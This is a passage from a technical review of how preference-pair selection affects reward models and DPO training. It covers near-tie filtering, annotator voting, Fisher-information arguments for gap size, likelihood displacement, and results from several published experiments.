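| Loss | Reward model | Reward model, first trained on ratings | DPO, AlpacaEval 2 | DPO, Arena-Hard |
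|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5 | 92.7 | 40.4% | 52.8% |
| Margin | 91.5 | 93.0 | 41.1% | 52.6% |
| Multiplied | 92.7 | 93.7 | 41.0% | 52.9% |

Multiplying the loss improved both reward models by at least a point, while the margin had almost no effect. One reason may be that the margin barely changes the updates at the start of training, when the two scores are about equal. A "much better" pair then gets an update only 1.3 times as strong as a "slightly better" one, compared with 3 times when the loss is multiplied.

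For DPO, the differences are too small to be meaningful. The standard error on AlpacaEval 2 is about 1.7 points, and the paper's main evidence for the multiplied version is a lead of less than a tenth of a point on MT-Bench's ten-point scale.

Multiplying the loss by the human rating of preference strength is a milder form of discarding, because it gives slight preferences a weight of one third where a filter would give them zero. A reward model's score difference can replace the human rating, as in DPO-rc, a variant described in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025). But errors in the reward model's scores then carry over into the weights.

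Human annotators use rating scales differently, so one person's "slightly better" may be another's "better". Stiennon and colleagues dealt with this on a nine-point confidence scale by working out a separate cut-off for each labeler, above which that person's choices should match the researchers' 80% of the time. This makes the ratings comparable, but it needs a shared set of pairs that the researchers have also judged. Another approach, the idea behind *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025), is to ask annotators which of two preferences is stronger. Two annotators can then agree on the order even if they would put the preferences at different points on a scale.

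### Why did discarding help some teams and not others?

For Llama 3, Meta ran DPO only on pairs in which annotators had rated the winner "better" or "significantly better". Stiennon and colleagues, however, found that filtering generally reduced their reward models' accuracy. Low-confidence labels were less useful than high-confidence ones, but including them was still better than leaving them out. Dropping the labelers who agreed least with the researchers didn't help either.

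Reward models may tolerate noisy labels better than DPO does. The TL;DR results fit this, because filtering the same dataset hurt Stiennon and colleagues' reward models and, if anything, helped Chen and colleagues' DPO runs. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Meta also removed pairs with similar responses before training Llama 3's reward model.

The amount of data also matters when deciding whether to discard near-ties. Meta had collected over 1.4 million comparisons by the time of Llama 2, so it could drop many and still have plenty left. Stiennon and colleagues had about 65,000. HelpSteer2-Preference has only 7,118 pairs, but Wang and colleagues still left out the 22% of pairs whose average preference rounded to zero because they worried that these would add noise.

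I think the biggest difference is in what the teams threw away. Stiennon and colleagues' labelers agreed with the researchers about 73% of the time overall. If half the labels cleared the 80% threshold, the other half must have matched the researchers about 66% of the time. Even if two thirds cleared it, the rest would have matched about 59% of the time. Many of those "low-confidence" labels were evidently on pairs with a real difference in quality. Chen and colleagues' tied pairs differed, since reversing their labels did no harm.

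Before filtering, developers can have careful judges relabel a few hundred of the doubtful pairs and check how often the new labels match the old ones. If the match rate is close to 50%, the original labels are nearly useless for telling which response is better. If it is well above 50%, giving them less weight makes more sense than deleting them. Under the earlier formula for agreement, a match rate of 58% means that an individual label is right about 70% of the time if all the pairs are equally hard.

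### Three votes or three pairs?

A developer can also pay for more votes per pair. In the TL;DR data, taking the majority of three votes raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. If the labelers' errors had been independent, the majority should have reached 81%. The shortfall makes sense because labelers tend to make mistakes on the same hard pairs, and the researchers' own choices were noisy.

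The same money would have bought single votes on three pairs. Suppose that many pairs bear on the same question, such as whether accuracy should outweigh coverage, and treat the agreement rates as accuracy. A label that is right with probability $p$ then contributes information in proportion to

$$\frac{(2p-1)^2}{1-(2p-1)^2}.$$

This is 0.24 for a label at 72% and 0.41 for a label at 77%. Three single-vote pairs therefore total 0.72, about 1.75 times the 0.41 from one pair with three votes.

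But new pairs cost money, because someone may have to write the prompt and the responses may be expensive to generate. Three votes per pair become better value once producing a pair costs about 1.8 times as much as a vote. Asking for a third vote only when the first two disagree gives the same majority label for less money. These labelers agreed 72% of the time, so this method would take an average of 2.28 votes per pair and lower the break-even point to about 0.8 times the cost of a vote.

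Extra votes add little accuracy on near-ties, the pairs that seem to need them most. If each judge has a 55% chance of picking the better response, a majority of three picks it 57% of the time. More votes can reveal that a pair is a near-tie, but three aren't enough to do it reliably. With three votes per pair, a filter that kept only unanimous pairs would keep about a quarter of the pairs with evenly divided support and discard about 48% of the pairs that 80% of judges would decide the same way.

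HelpSteer2-Preference shows how much the details of such a filter matter. For each pair, Wang and colleagues kept the three most similar annotations and averaged them. They dropped the pair if the three were more than two points apart (10% of tasks) or if the average rounded to zero. Because the scale has no zero, these rules leave only pairs where all three annotations favour the same response.

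This rule is stricter when there are fewer annotators. Suppose two responses are equally good and every annotator picks one at random as "slightly better". With three annotators, the pair is kept 25% of the time. With four, it is kept unless the vote is 2–2, which is 62.5% of the time. With five, at least three always agree, so the pair is always kept. Because the rule keeps three agreeing votes and ignores the others, a 3–2 split enters the dataset as a unanimous preference.

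The same rule helps explain why a chance-corrected measure of agreement rose from 0.489 to 0.843 after the first filter, and to 0.878 after the second. Choosing the most similar annotations would raise agreement even among people who answered at random. The rule probably also inflates the share of equally rated pairs on which annotators seemed to have a consistent preference (45.5%).

A developer who has several votes per pair can avoid the filter by training on vote shares. If a fraction $q$ of judges chose $A$, the loss becomes $-q\log\sigma(\Delta) - (1-q)\log\sigma(-\Delta)$, where $\Delta$ is the reward for $A$ minus the reward for the other response. This loss is smallest at $\Delta = \ln\frac{q}{1-q}$, which is 0.69 for a 2–1 vote in favour of $A$ and zero for an even vote. Unlike Meta's margin, it trains the model to give two responses similar scores when the vote is close. But it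 treats a pair that divides the judges the same as a pair they consider equally good, so a developer who cares about opposed preferences has to keep the individual votes.

### What a filter leaves behind

Discarding near-ties also changes the mix of prompts, because some prompts produce far more near-ties than others. In the earlier example, half the prompts had a spread of 0.2 in response quality and half had a spread of 1.8. A perfect filter would remove 85% of the pairs from the first group and only 13% from the second, so the low-spread prompts would supply about 15% of the training pairs instead of half. Losing simple factual questions that the model already answers well may not matter. But the low-spread group also includes problems that the model nearly always fails, and the developer may have added those on purpose.

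The filter also changes which differences the reward model is trained on. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that if every rejected response is obviously bad, a reward model may learn coarse preferences about refusals or format but not subtle truthfulness. A summary with one minor factual error might lose only 58% of its comparisons, so a strict filter would remove many such pairs and keep the ones where a summary is incoherent. The reward model would then have few examples from which to learn to penalise minor errors.

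Llama 3's annotators sometimes edited the response they had chosen to improve it further, which ranked the edited response first, the chosen one second and the rejected one third. This could make near-ties usable, because the edited response should be clearly better than the one it came from. Editing takes more work than voting, but it keeps the prompt in the dataset, and the model can learn a small distinction from a fairly reliable label.

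## In theory, does a close pair teach more than a clear one?

A close pair usually doesn't teach more than a clear one. Its label is the hardest to predict, but much of that unpredictability is noise in the judge's choice. If two responses differ in a single quality, a label is most informative about how much judges value that quality when the gap is about 2.4 log-odds and 92% of judges agree. Close pairs are more useful when the responses differ widely in several qualities and those differences cancel out. In DPO, a near-tie contributes little at the start of training, and training on a pair of very similar responses can make both less likely.

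### The case for close pairs

If 99% of judges would choose the same response, asking one more adds little information. Entropy, the average surprise of an outcome, quantifies this. A label equally likely to go either way has an entropy of 1 bit, compared with 0.47 bits when 90% of judges agree and 0.08 bits when 99% do. The survey *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) describes uncertainty sampling, a common method based on this idea, in which judges compare the pairs on which the reward model is least confident. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, compare an obvious pair to a chess game between a world champion and a beginner, which reveals little about either player's ability.

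But a label can be unpredictable without being informative. Suppose a developer considers two reward models equally plausible. If both predict that response A has a 50% chance of winning, the label has one bit of entropy but can't help the developer choose between them. If one predicts 90% and the other 10%, the average is still 50%, but the label now gives 0.53 bits of information about which model is right. That is the original bit minus the 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the label that would remain even if the developer knew the right model.

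A predicted probability of 50% can mean that the reward model's training data gives little evidence about which response is better, or that it gives good evidence of a tie. Uncertainty sampling treats these cases alike. Bayesian active learning by disagreement, one of the alternatives that Shen and colleagues tested, is designed to distinguish them.

### How much does one label reveal?

Fisher information measures how precisely data can pin down an unknown quantity. To calculate it for one comparison, suppose that the reward is a weighted sum of features of the response, such as accuracy and coverage:

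$$r(x,y) = w^\top \phi(x,y), \qquad \delta = \phi(x,A) - \phi(x,B), \qquad p = \sigma(w^\top \delta).$$

Here $\phi(x,y)$ lists the features, $w$ lists their weights, $\delta$ is the feature difference between the two responses, and $p$ is the probability that a judge picks $A$. Let $h$ be 1 if the judge picks $A$ and 0 otherwise. The log-likelihood of the label is $h\log p + (1-h)\log(1-p)$, and its gradient with respect to $w$ is $(h-p)\,\delta$. Fisher information is the expected outer product of this gradient with itself. Since $h$ has variance $p(1-p)$, this gives

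$$I(w) = E\big[(h-p)^2\big]\,\delta\delta^\top = p(1-p)\,\delta\delta^\top .$$

Information from independent comparisons adds up. With many comparisons, the covariance matrix of the estimated weights is approximately the inverse of the total information, so more information means smaller errors.

The label variance $p(1-p)$ favours close pairs because it peaks at 0.25 for a tie and drops to 0.09 at 90% agreement. But the outer product $\delta\delta^\top$ grows with the square of the feature difference and is zero when the responses have the same features. A choice between "Paris is the capital" and "The capital is Paris" has the highest possible label variance but provides almost no information. Shen and colleagues therefore recommend pairs with moderate reward differences and varied features.

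The formula is exact only for a linear reward model with known features. For neural reward models, Shen and colleagues apply it to the last layer, treat that layer's inputs as fixed features, and estimate $p$ with the current model. The selection can therefore go wrong if the features are poor or the early estimates of $p$ are far off.

### The best gap for a single quality

Suppose two responses differ only in how many correct facts they contain. Response $A$ has $z$ more than $B$, and each is worth $w$ log-odds, so the quality gap is $d = wz$. The information about $w$ from one label is

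$$z^2\,p(1-p) = \frac{d^2\,p(1-p)}{w^2}.$$

The weight $w$ is the same for every pair, so the best gap maximises $d^2 p(1-p)$. Setting the derivative to zero gives $d\tanh(d/2) = 2$, so $d \approx 2.4$.

| Quality gap | Judges who agree | Label variance | Information, relative to the best gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.250 | 0% |
| 0.2 | 55% | 0.248 | 2% |
| 0.4 | 60% | 0.240 | 9% |
| 1 | 73% | 0.197 | 45% |
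| 2 | 88% | 0.105 | 96% |
| 2.4 | 92% | 0.076 | 100% |
| 3 | 95% | 0.045 | 93% |
| 4 | 98% | 0.018 | 64% |
| 6 | 99.8% | 0.002 | 20% |

About 11 labels on 60:40 pairs give as much information as one label at the best gap, which is 2.4. Any gap between 1.6 and 3.4 gives at least 80% of the maximum information per label, so a developer doesn't have to hit 2.4 exactly.

Random pairs from one model mostly fall well below this range. If the model's responses have a spread of 0.5 in this single quality, the average label carries about 21% of the maximum information. Doubling the spread to 1 raises the share to 46%.

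These figures assume that judges follow Bradley-Terry even on very clear pairs. If judges instead choose at random one time in ten, whatever the gap, the most informative gap falls to about 2.0, and a label there carries about 40% less information than the maximum without random choices. Random choices remove more information on clear pairs, where a single wrong label is strong evidence against the true weight. The loss is more than three quarters at a gap of 4, but about a fifth on a 60:40 pair.

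### Near-ties between very different responses

With several qualities, a near-tie can be highly informative. In the earlier example of the bride-to-be, labelers split four to three between a broader summary and a more accurate one. Suppose that coverage and accuracy each have a weight of 1, and that the broader summary is ahead by 2 on coverage and behind by 2 on accuracy. The quality gap is zero, and the information matrix is

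$$\tfrac14 \begin{pmatrix} 2 \\ -2 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 2 & -2 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

If accuracy had a weight of 1.5, the share of judges choosing the broader summary would drop from 50% to 27%. So labels on pairs like this show how much coverage judges will give up for accuracy. If the summaries differed by only 0.1 on each quality, the share would drop only to 49%, and detecting the change would take a huge number of labels.

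These pairs can't measure how much judges care about the two qualities overall, because increasing both weights equally leaves the gap at zero. Measuring this requires pairs in which one response is better on both.

A pair of equally good responses, such as two correct proofs by different routes, can teach a reward model that a feature doesn't matter. If 100 pairs differ by one unit in a feature and judges split evenly, the feature's estimated weight is close to zero, with a standard error of 0.2. Near-ties between responses in different styles could therefore stop a reward model from rewarding a style that judges don't care about.

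Shen and colleagues get a useful mix by choosing the batch of pairs that maximises the determinant of the total Fisher information, a classical method called D-optimal design. The determinant is zero if every pair involves the same trade-off, so the method favours batches whose pairs involve different trade-offs. In their tests, it beat both uncertainty sampling and choosing the pairs with the widest reward margins.

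### What one pair does in DPO

Fisher information measures what an ideal analyst could learn from a label. DPO instead takes small steps, and a single pair labelled $A$ over $B$ moves the model's parameters in the direction

$$\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\delta, \qquad \delta = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(A\mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(B\mid x),$$

where $m = \beta\,[h_\theta(x,A) - h_\theta(x,B)]$ is the model's current margin for $A$. The vector $\delta$ again describes how the responses differ, now in terms of the parameters that would make each one more likely. Cai and colleagues analyse DPO by treating $\delta$ as fixed, which is a good approximation early in training.

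At the start, every margin is zero, so every pair has a weight of $\sigma(0) = 1/2$. If a share $p$ of judges prefers $A$, the label pushes the model towards $A$ with probability $p$ and towards $B$ otherwise. The expected first step is

$$\tfrac12\beta\,p\,\delta - \tfrac12\beta\,(1-p)\,\delta = \tfrac12\beta\,(2p-1)\,\delta .$$

The factor $2p-1$ is 0.1 at 55% agreement and 0.8 at 90%, so for the same $\delta$ the clearer pair moves the model eight times as far on average. Updates from the close pair are also noisier: at 55% agreement, it takes about 100 labels on similar pairs for the expected movement to match the standard deviation of the noise, while at 90% one label is enough.

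Near-ties can matter more later in training, once the model has a margin $m$ and the expected step is proportional to $p - \sigma(m)$. Kim and colleagues prove a related result for single responses, that one DPO step makes a response more likely if its true chance of winning is higher than the model implies, and less likely if it is lower. Suppose training on clear pairs has given the model a margin of 3 on a pair that is really tied. The model then implies a 95% chance of winning, so $p - \sigma(m)$ is about $-0.45$. The expected step reduces the margin and is as large as the first step from a pair with 95% agreement. This would explain why tied pairs made Chen and colleagues' translation models less overconfident even when the labels were effectively random.

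The feature difference also limits what a model can learn from a pair. Cai and colleagues give the example of a program that should return the largest number in a list. A wrong program that returns the smallest number differs from the correct one in its main task. A program that returns the larger of zero and the list's largest number fails only when every number is negative, so the model learns about that mistake and little else from the pair.

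Kim and colleagues use a simple model, in which each response is a number, to show when wider pairs help. They compare pairs of two random samples with pairs that contain the best of $K$ samples and one random sample. If the model's average response is $b$ standard deviations from the ideal and $K$ is very large, the best-of-$K$ pairs give about $(1+b^2)/2$ times as much Fisher information as the random pairs, or five times as much at $b = 3$. When the average is close to the ideal, they give at most three quarters as much, because the best response is then usually near the centre of the distribution and so not far from a typical one.

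### When both responses become less likely

DPO only requires the difference between the winner's and loser's log-probabilities to grow, so both can fall as long as the loser's falls further. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls a fall in the winner's probability "likelihood displacement" and shows that it tends to be worse when the two responses are similar.

This happens because whatever the responses have in common cancels out. A language model scores each possible next token by multiplying a vector for the token with a vector for the context. Training it to prefer "No" over "Never" moves the context vector along the difference between the two token vectors. In a made-up example with two features, denial and emphasis, "No" is (1, 0), "Never" is (1, 1) and "Yes" is (−1, −0.5). The difference between "No" and "Never" is (0, −1), so training reduces emphasis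 and doesn't reinforce denial. The score for "No" stays the same, while the score for "Never" falls and the score for "Yes" rises. If the three tokens start with probabilities of 85%, 5% and 10%, moving the context vector by 4 units leaves "No" at 53%, "Never" near zero and "Yes" at 46%.

Razin and colleagues observed this in real models trained with DPO on a single prompt with one-token answers. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" over "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01 on average over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. Displacement isn't always harmful. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" over "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but the tokens that gained most were variants such as lowercase "yes".

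For longer responses, they derive a similarity score from the model's internal vectors:

$$\text{CHES} = H_+^\top H_- - \lVert H_+\rVert^2 ,$$

where $H_+$ and $H_-$ are the sums of the model's hidden vectors over the tokens of the winner and the loser. The derivation treats the hidden vectors as free parameters, which they aren't in a real network. Even so, a high score identified the pairs that contributed most to displacement, while measures based on shared tokens did not. Near-identical wording is therefore a warning sign but not a reliable test. Because the vectors are sums, length matters too, and a long loser can score higher than an exact copy of the winner.

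When Razin and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, because probability moved from the preferred refusals to harmful answers. Two samples from a model that usually refuses will often both be refusals, so on-policy safety pairs may be particularly prone to this shift. Removing the pairs with high CHES scores prevented the drop, and worked better than adding a loss term that raises the probability of the preferred response.

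Kim and colleagues' theorem doesn't account for how training on one response changes the probability of similar ones. In their experiment, one training step on a single pair raised the winner's probability and lowered the loser's, but a step on a whole dataset lowered the probability of many winners.

### Do large gaps speed up training?

Su, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Reveal the Mystery of DPO*, argue that DPO converges faster on pairs with large gaps in both true reward and the model's own probabilities. They assume a softmax policy, bounded gradients and suitably shrinking learning rates, and compare their proposal with sampling pairs uniformly. Their result is an upper bound on the smallest squared gradient reached during training, and part of the bound is multiplied by

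$$1 + \mu\gamma c .$$

Here $\gamma$ is an upper limit on the share of possible pairs with large gaps of both kinds, $\mu$ is how often the developer samples those pairs relative to uniform sampling, and $c$ is between −1 and −0.75. With $\gamma = 0.2$ and $c = -0.8$, the factor is 0.84 under uniform sampling and 0.68 if the developer samples large-gap pairs twice as often.

However, the theorem as printed requires $\mu$ to be between 0 and 1, which would mean sampling large-gap pairs less often and would raise the bound. The conclusion follows only if $\mu$ is greater than 1. Even then, a smaller upper bound doesn't prove that training is faster, and a small gradient doesn't mean that the model is good, because the gradient can also be small when the model already ranks the pairs correctly and has little left to learn from them.

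### Do large gaps reduce estimation error?

Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, compare the usual loss, which gives the winner full credit, with an ideal loss that weights the two possible outcomes by their probabilities, $p$ and $1-p$. They conclude that the mean squared difference between the two losses is smaller when preference gaps are large and similar across pairs. They assume that the Bradley-Terry model holds and that the labelled winner is the better response.

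For one pair with reward margin $\Delta$, the squared difference is $(1-p)^2\Delta^2$. Lin and colleagues average the two factors separately, as if $p$ and $\Delta$ were unrelated, and base their conclusion on the part that contains $p$. But $p = \sigma(\Delta)$ in their setup, so a larger margin raises $\Delta^2$ and lowers $(1-p)^2$. The product is zero at a tie, largest at a margin of about 1.3 (78% agreement), and smaller beyond that. Their conclusion therefore holds only for pairs that are already fairly clear.

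There is a better argument that treating a label as certain does the most harm on close pairs. Training depends on the slope of the loss, not its value. If a share $p$ of judges agree with the label, treating it as certain changes the slope by exactly $1-p$, which is 0.45 at 55% agreement and 0.1 at 90%. These errors average out over many similar pairs if the labels are random draws from judges' preferences.

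### How often each pair appears

How often each pair is compared can matter as much as the gap between its responses. *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that DPO finds the reward function closest to the true one among those the model can express, and that which one is closest depends on how often each pair appears in the data. If the model can express the true reward exactly, these counts make no difference with unlimited data. If it can't, they can change the result even when the labels follow Bradley-Terry perfectly.

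One example has three responses with rewards of 3, 2 and 1, and a model with a single adjustable parameter. Raising the parameter makes the middle response more likely and the best one less likely. If nearly all comparisons are between the middle and worst responses, DPO raises the parameter because the middle response usually wins. With $\beta = 10$ and only those comparisons, the probability of the best response falls from 33% to 30%, while that of the middle one rises to 37%. If most comparisons are between the best and middle responses, DPO lowers the parameter, which makes the best response more likely.

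The gap is 1 in both of those comparisons, so gap size doesn't explain the opposite results. If the other two comparisons are equally common, the failure begins when the middle-against-worst comparison is about 3.65 times as common as each of them. The example exaggerates the problem because a language model has far more than one parameter. Gopalan and colleagues also analyse only the case where a large $\beta$ keeps the model close to its starting point. Still, filtering pairs by gap changes the mix of comparisons, so it could have a similar effect.

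Cai and colleagues' bound for DPO compares sources of losing responses by the total movement $a$ they cause along the direction that improves performance, and by the share $c$ of that movement that goes the wrong way. The bound doesn't include the quality gap. The net benefit is $a(1-2c)$, minus an error term that grows with the square of the total step size. Before the error term, a source with $a = 1$ and $c = 0.2$ has a net benefit of 0.6, while one with $a = 2$ and $c = 0.4$ has 0.4. Neither $a$ nor $c$ is directly observable, so developers can't use the bound to choose pairs without running experiments.

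## In training experiments, which gaps have worked best?

Wide gaps have usually worked better than narrow ones, but the widest gaps have sometimes done worse than slightly narrower ones. In the most detailed experiment, the best pairs had a winner well above the model's average response and a loser between the average and two standard deviations below it. Another study found that large gaps worked worse than small ones, probably because its large gaps depended on very poor losing responses. Close pairs might do badly because of wrong labels or because the two responses differ only slightly, and no experiment has separated these causes. A rough calculation suggests that the small differences matter more.

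### Twenty-one pairings from one model

Xiao and colleagues sampled 200 responses to each UltraFeedback prompt and scored them with ArmoRM. For each prompt, they picked seven responses: the highest-scoring, the lowest-scoring, and those closest to the mean score and to one and two standard deviations on either side of it. Seven responses make 21 pairings, so they used DPO to train 21 versions of each of four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

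Training Llama-3-8B-Instruct on pairs with one response two standard deviations above the mean and the other two below raised its length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 23.75% to 48.18%. When both responses were good, at two and one standard deviations above the mean, the win rate rose only to 34.63%. None of the 84 trained models did worse than before training.

They repeated 11 of the pairings for this model with 400 samples per prompt. The table gives length-adjusted win rates.

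| Loser's reward | Winner: highest of 400 | Winner: two deviations above mean |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest of 400 | 42.0% | 39.4% |
| Two deviations below mean | 49.1% | 50.7% |
| One deviation below mean | 48.3% | 48.4% |
| Mean | 48.2% | 46.8% |
| One deviation above mean | 42.3% | 35.2% |
| Two deviations above mean | 28.4% | – |

Xiao and colleagues recommend a rejected response that scores two standard deviations below the mean, but one at the mean did almost as well when the preferred response was the highest-scoring one. Differences of a point or two are probably due to chance, since one pairing scored 48.2% with 200 samples and 50.7% with 400.

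If scores are normally distributed, the highest of 400 is about three standard deviations above the mean, so the best results in the first column come from gaps of three to five standard deviations. The rough estimate given earlier for a different model put one standard deviation at 0.65 log-odds. If this model's spread is similar, the gaps are 2.0 to 3.3 log-odds, a range that happens to include the theoretical optimum of 2.4. The true gaps were probably smaller, because scorer errors inflate the margin.

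Gap size can't explain the whole table. Under the same assumption, two of the pairings have a gap of about five standard deviations, but their results differ. Pairing the highest response with a loser two deviations below the mean reached 49.1%, while pairing a winner two deviations above the mean with the lowest response reached only 39.4%. Something about the lowest response seems to be the problem.

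### Why is the lowest response a poor loser?

The usual method of pairing the best response with the worst did less well when the number of samples was large. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the win rate was 45.2% with 5 samples, 46.9% with 20, 43.0% with 60 and 42.0% with 400. Xiao and colleagues attribute the decline to overfitting, because the training loss was lowest on these pairs even though the trained model was not the best. They argue that a very large reward margin saturates the DPO loss and weakens the learning signal.

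The mistake in that argument is to treat the gap between the reward model's scores as the margin in the DPO loss. The DPO margin is computed from the model in training and starts at zero for every pair, however large the score gap is.

A simpler explanation is that the lowest of several hundred responses is often broken, for example cut off or stuck in a loop. If one response in 200 is broken, the lowest of 5 will be broken for about 2.5% of prompts, and the lowest of 400 for about 87%. Learning to avoid such a rare failure does little to improve a model's ordinary answers. Cai and colleagues' gibberish losers were an extreme case, since they were easy to reject and the model learned almost nothing from them.

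Xiao and colleagues also tried losing responses three and four standard deviations below the mean and found that they did about as badly as the lowest-scoring response. This adds little evidence, because all three choices mostly picked the same responses. With 200 normally distributed scores per prompt, only about a quarter of prompts have any response more than three standard deviations below the mean, so the lowest-scoring response is usually the closest match to both targets.

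In their practical recipe, the winner is the highest-scoring of all the samples and the loser is the lowest-scoring of a random five. As the total number of samples rose from 5 to 200, win rates rose for all four models, apart from a slight drop for Llama-3-8B-Instruct between 100 and 200. They describe the lowest of five as a stand-in for a response two standard deviations below the mean. If scores are normally distributed, it averages only about 1.2 standard deviations below, but judging by the table, this seems to make little difference.

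### Two random samples against the best and worst of five

In the same experiments, Xiao and colleagues directly compared ordinary on-policy pairs with selected ones, using ArmoRM to label both. They drew only two responses per prompt for the ordinary pairs. For the selected pairs, they matched the best of five responses with the worst, which roughly doubles the expected score gap.

| Model | Before DPO | Two samples | Best and worst of five |
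|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, tuned on UltraChat | 7.5% | 10.7% | 16.6% |
| Mistral-7B, tuned on UltraChat | 6.9% | 15.1% | 16.0% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 23.8% | 31.9% | 45.2% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 17.6% | 22.0% | 31.0% |

Unselected pairs gave about a third of the improvement that selected pairs did for three of the models, but 90% of it for the Mistral model tuned on UltraChat, a dataset of synthetic conversations. The wider gap doesn't explain all of the extra improvement from selected pairs, because the best of five responses is also better than the better of two.

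Image generation shows a similar pattern. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Self-Improvement of Diffusion Models via Group Preference Optimization*, generated four images per prompt and scored them with the ImageReward reward model. DPO worked best on the pair with the largest score gap and worst on the pair with the smallest. Training on all six pairs gave results in between, although it used more data. This is only indirect evidence for language models, since images and text can fail in very different ways.

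### When large gaps did worst

He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *AIR* that moderate gaps worked better than both small and large ones. They started from a version of the 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model that had not yet had preference training. For each prompt, they took four responses from that model and four from a pool of other open models. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct rated each response separately from 0 to 9. They trained the model with DPO on 30,000 pairs in each run.

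The small-gap pairs differed by 1 rating point, the moderate ones by 2 or 3, and the large ones by at least 4. Moderate gaps beat small ones by 1.29 points and large ones by 5.42 on average across six benchmarks. On Arena-Hard, moderate gaps were only 0.2 points better than small ones but 11.8 points better than large ones. Moderate gaps also came first when Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct rated the responses.

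Small gaps did better than large ones here, the reverse of what Xiao and colleagues mostly found. The most likely reason is which models the losers came from. When the gap is at least 4 points, the loser can't score above 5, but 15 of the 17 models in the pool averaged more than 6. Phi-3-mini averaged 3.59, so it probably supplied far more than its share of these losers. Learning to avoid its mistakes may do little to improve a model that doesn't make them.

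A pair can also have a large gap without having a good winner. In a separate test, He and colleagues kept the distribution of gaps the same and varied the winner's score. Training on pairs whose winner scored 8 or 9 beat training on pairs whose winner scored 6 or less by 9.35 points on average, a bigger effect than any they found for gap size. Some of this effect may come from the prompts, because those with low-scoring winners may be unusually hard or badly written.

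They got better results from prompts on which different models' responses had similar scores. This finding and the one behind the advice to drop prompts with little spread may be the same effect measured in two ways, though they seem to conflict. The low-variance group included every prompt with a variance of up to 1.5, which is a standard deviation of up to 1.2 points. If scores are roughly normal, the best and worst of five responses at that limit differ by about 2.9 points on average, a moderate gap on their scale. In the high-variance group, with a variance above 3, they would differ by more than 4 points on average. Neither finding is much evidence about prompts on which all the responses are practically equal.

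### Mixed pairs, with the gap held constant

He and colleagues also compared sources of pairs, but unlike Huang and Goyal, they kept the distribution of score gaps the same. Pairs with one response from the trained model and one from another model beat pairs from other models alone by 1.38 points and pairs from the trained model alone by 2.56 points.

This differs from Huang and Goyal's result for LLaMA-2, which did best when trained on its own pairs. Their cross-model pairs contained no response from the model being trained, whereas every mixed pair in AIR included one. AIR also drew on many outside models, so the outside responses did not share a single style.

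Pairing responses from two sources worked only when the preferred response could come from either source. The table compares these ordinary mixed pairs with two versions in which the preferred response always came from the same source.

| Training pairs | Arena-Hard | WildBench | LiveBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.8 | 12.5 | 24.3 |
| Mixed, either source can win | 34.7 | 28.0 | 25.5 |
| Mixed, trained model always wins | 27.6 | 22.0 | 20.5 |
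| Mixed, outside model always wins | 15.9 | 12.4 | 19.3 |

In both fixed versions, the winner had a high rating and the loser a low one, so wrong labels are unlikely to explain the drop. He and colleagues think the model learned superficial signs of where a response came from. They add that when the outside model's responses always win, DPO keeps lowering the probability of the trained model's own text. This is further evidence that a correct label and a clear gap aren't enough if a response's source predicts whether it wins.

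When He and colleagues added their recommendations one at a time, using 14,000 pairs, choosing moderate gaps raised the average score by 0.45 points. Requiring higher-scoring winners added 1.36 points, mixing sources 0.65, and choosing low-variance prompts 1.07. These figures depend on the order of the steps and have no error bars, but they don't suggest that adjusting the gap is the most valuable step for a developer.

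### Does a reward model need some hard pairs?

Gooding and Mansoor sorted pairs by how often people agreed, so they didn't need a reward model to measure the gap. From TL;DR comparisons with more than one vote, they made four training sets of 2,000 pairs: the pairs with the highest agreement, the pairs with the lowest, a set that matched the full data's spread of agreement levels, and a random sample. They trained a 13-billion-parameter reward model on each set.

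On 1,267 held-out comparisons, the set with a spread of agreement levels produced the most accurate reward model. The low-agreement set produced clearly the least accurate one, which also learned most slowly. The two sets again ranked first and last when the reward models were used to train a small summariser with reinforcement learning, measured by how much the wording of its summaries overlapped with reference summaries.

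They also checked the reward models against expert ratings of news summaries. The table gives Kendall rank correlations, which are 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. "Consistency" means factual agreement with the article.

| Training pairs | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest agreement | −0.13 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| Highest agreement | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
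| Spread of agreement | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Random sample | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.60 |

Gooding and Mansoor offer only weak evidence for their conclusion that a reward model learns different aspects of quality from pairs with different levels of agreement. They acknowledge that the random set had nearly the same distribution of agreement as the spread set, yet the correlation for consistency was 0.69 with the random set and 0.35 with the spread set. If two similar samples of 2,000 pairs can differ by that much, chance could also account for the differences between the spread set and the high-agreement set. The random set had the highest average correlation of the four sets.

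The poor result for the low-agreement set is more convincing, because that set came last on almost every measure. A dataset can still include some close pairs, since the spread and random sets both did and performed at least as well overall as the high-agreement set. Gooding and Mansoor suggest generating and labelling the easy comparisons automatically and leaving the subtle ones to annotators.

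### Filtering human labels by reward difference

Lin and colleagues tested their argument for large gaps on HH-RLHF, a public dataset of about 160,000 human comparisons of helpfulness and harmlessness. They trained a first reward model on the data, measured its margin on every training pair, and kept the 40% to 90% of pairs with the largest margins. They then trained a new reward model on these pairs and used it for reinforcement learning.

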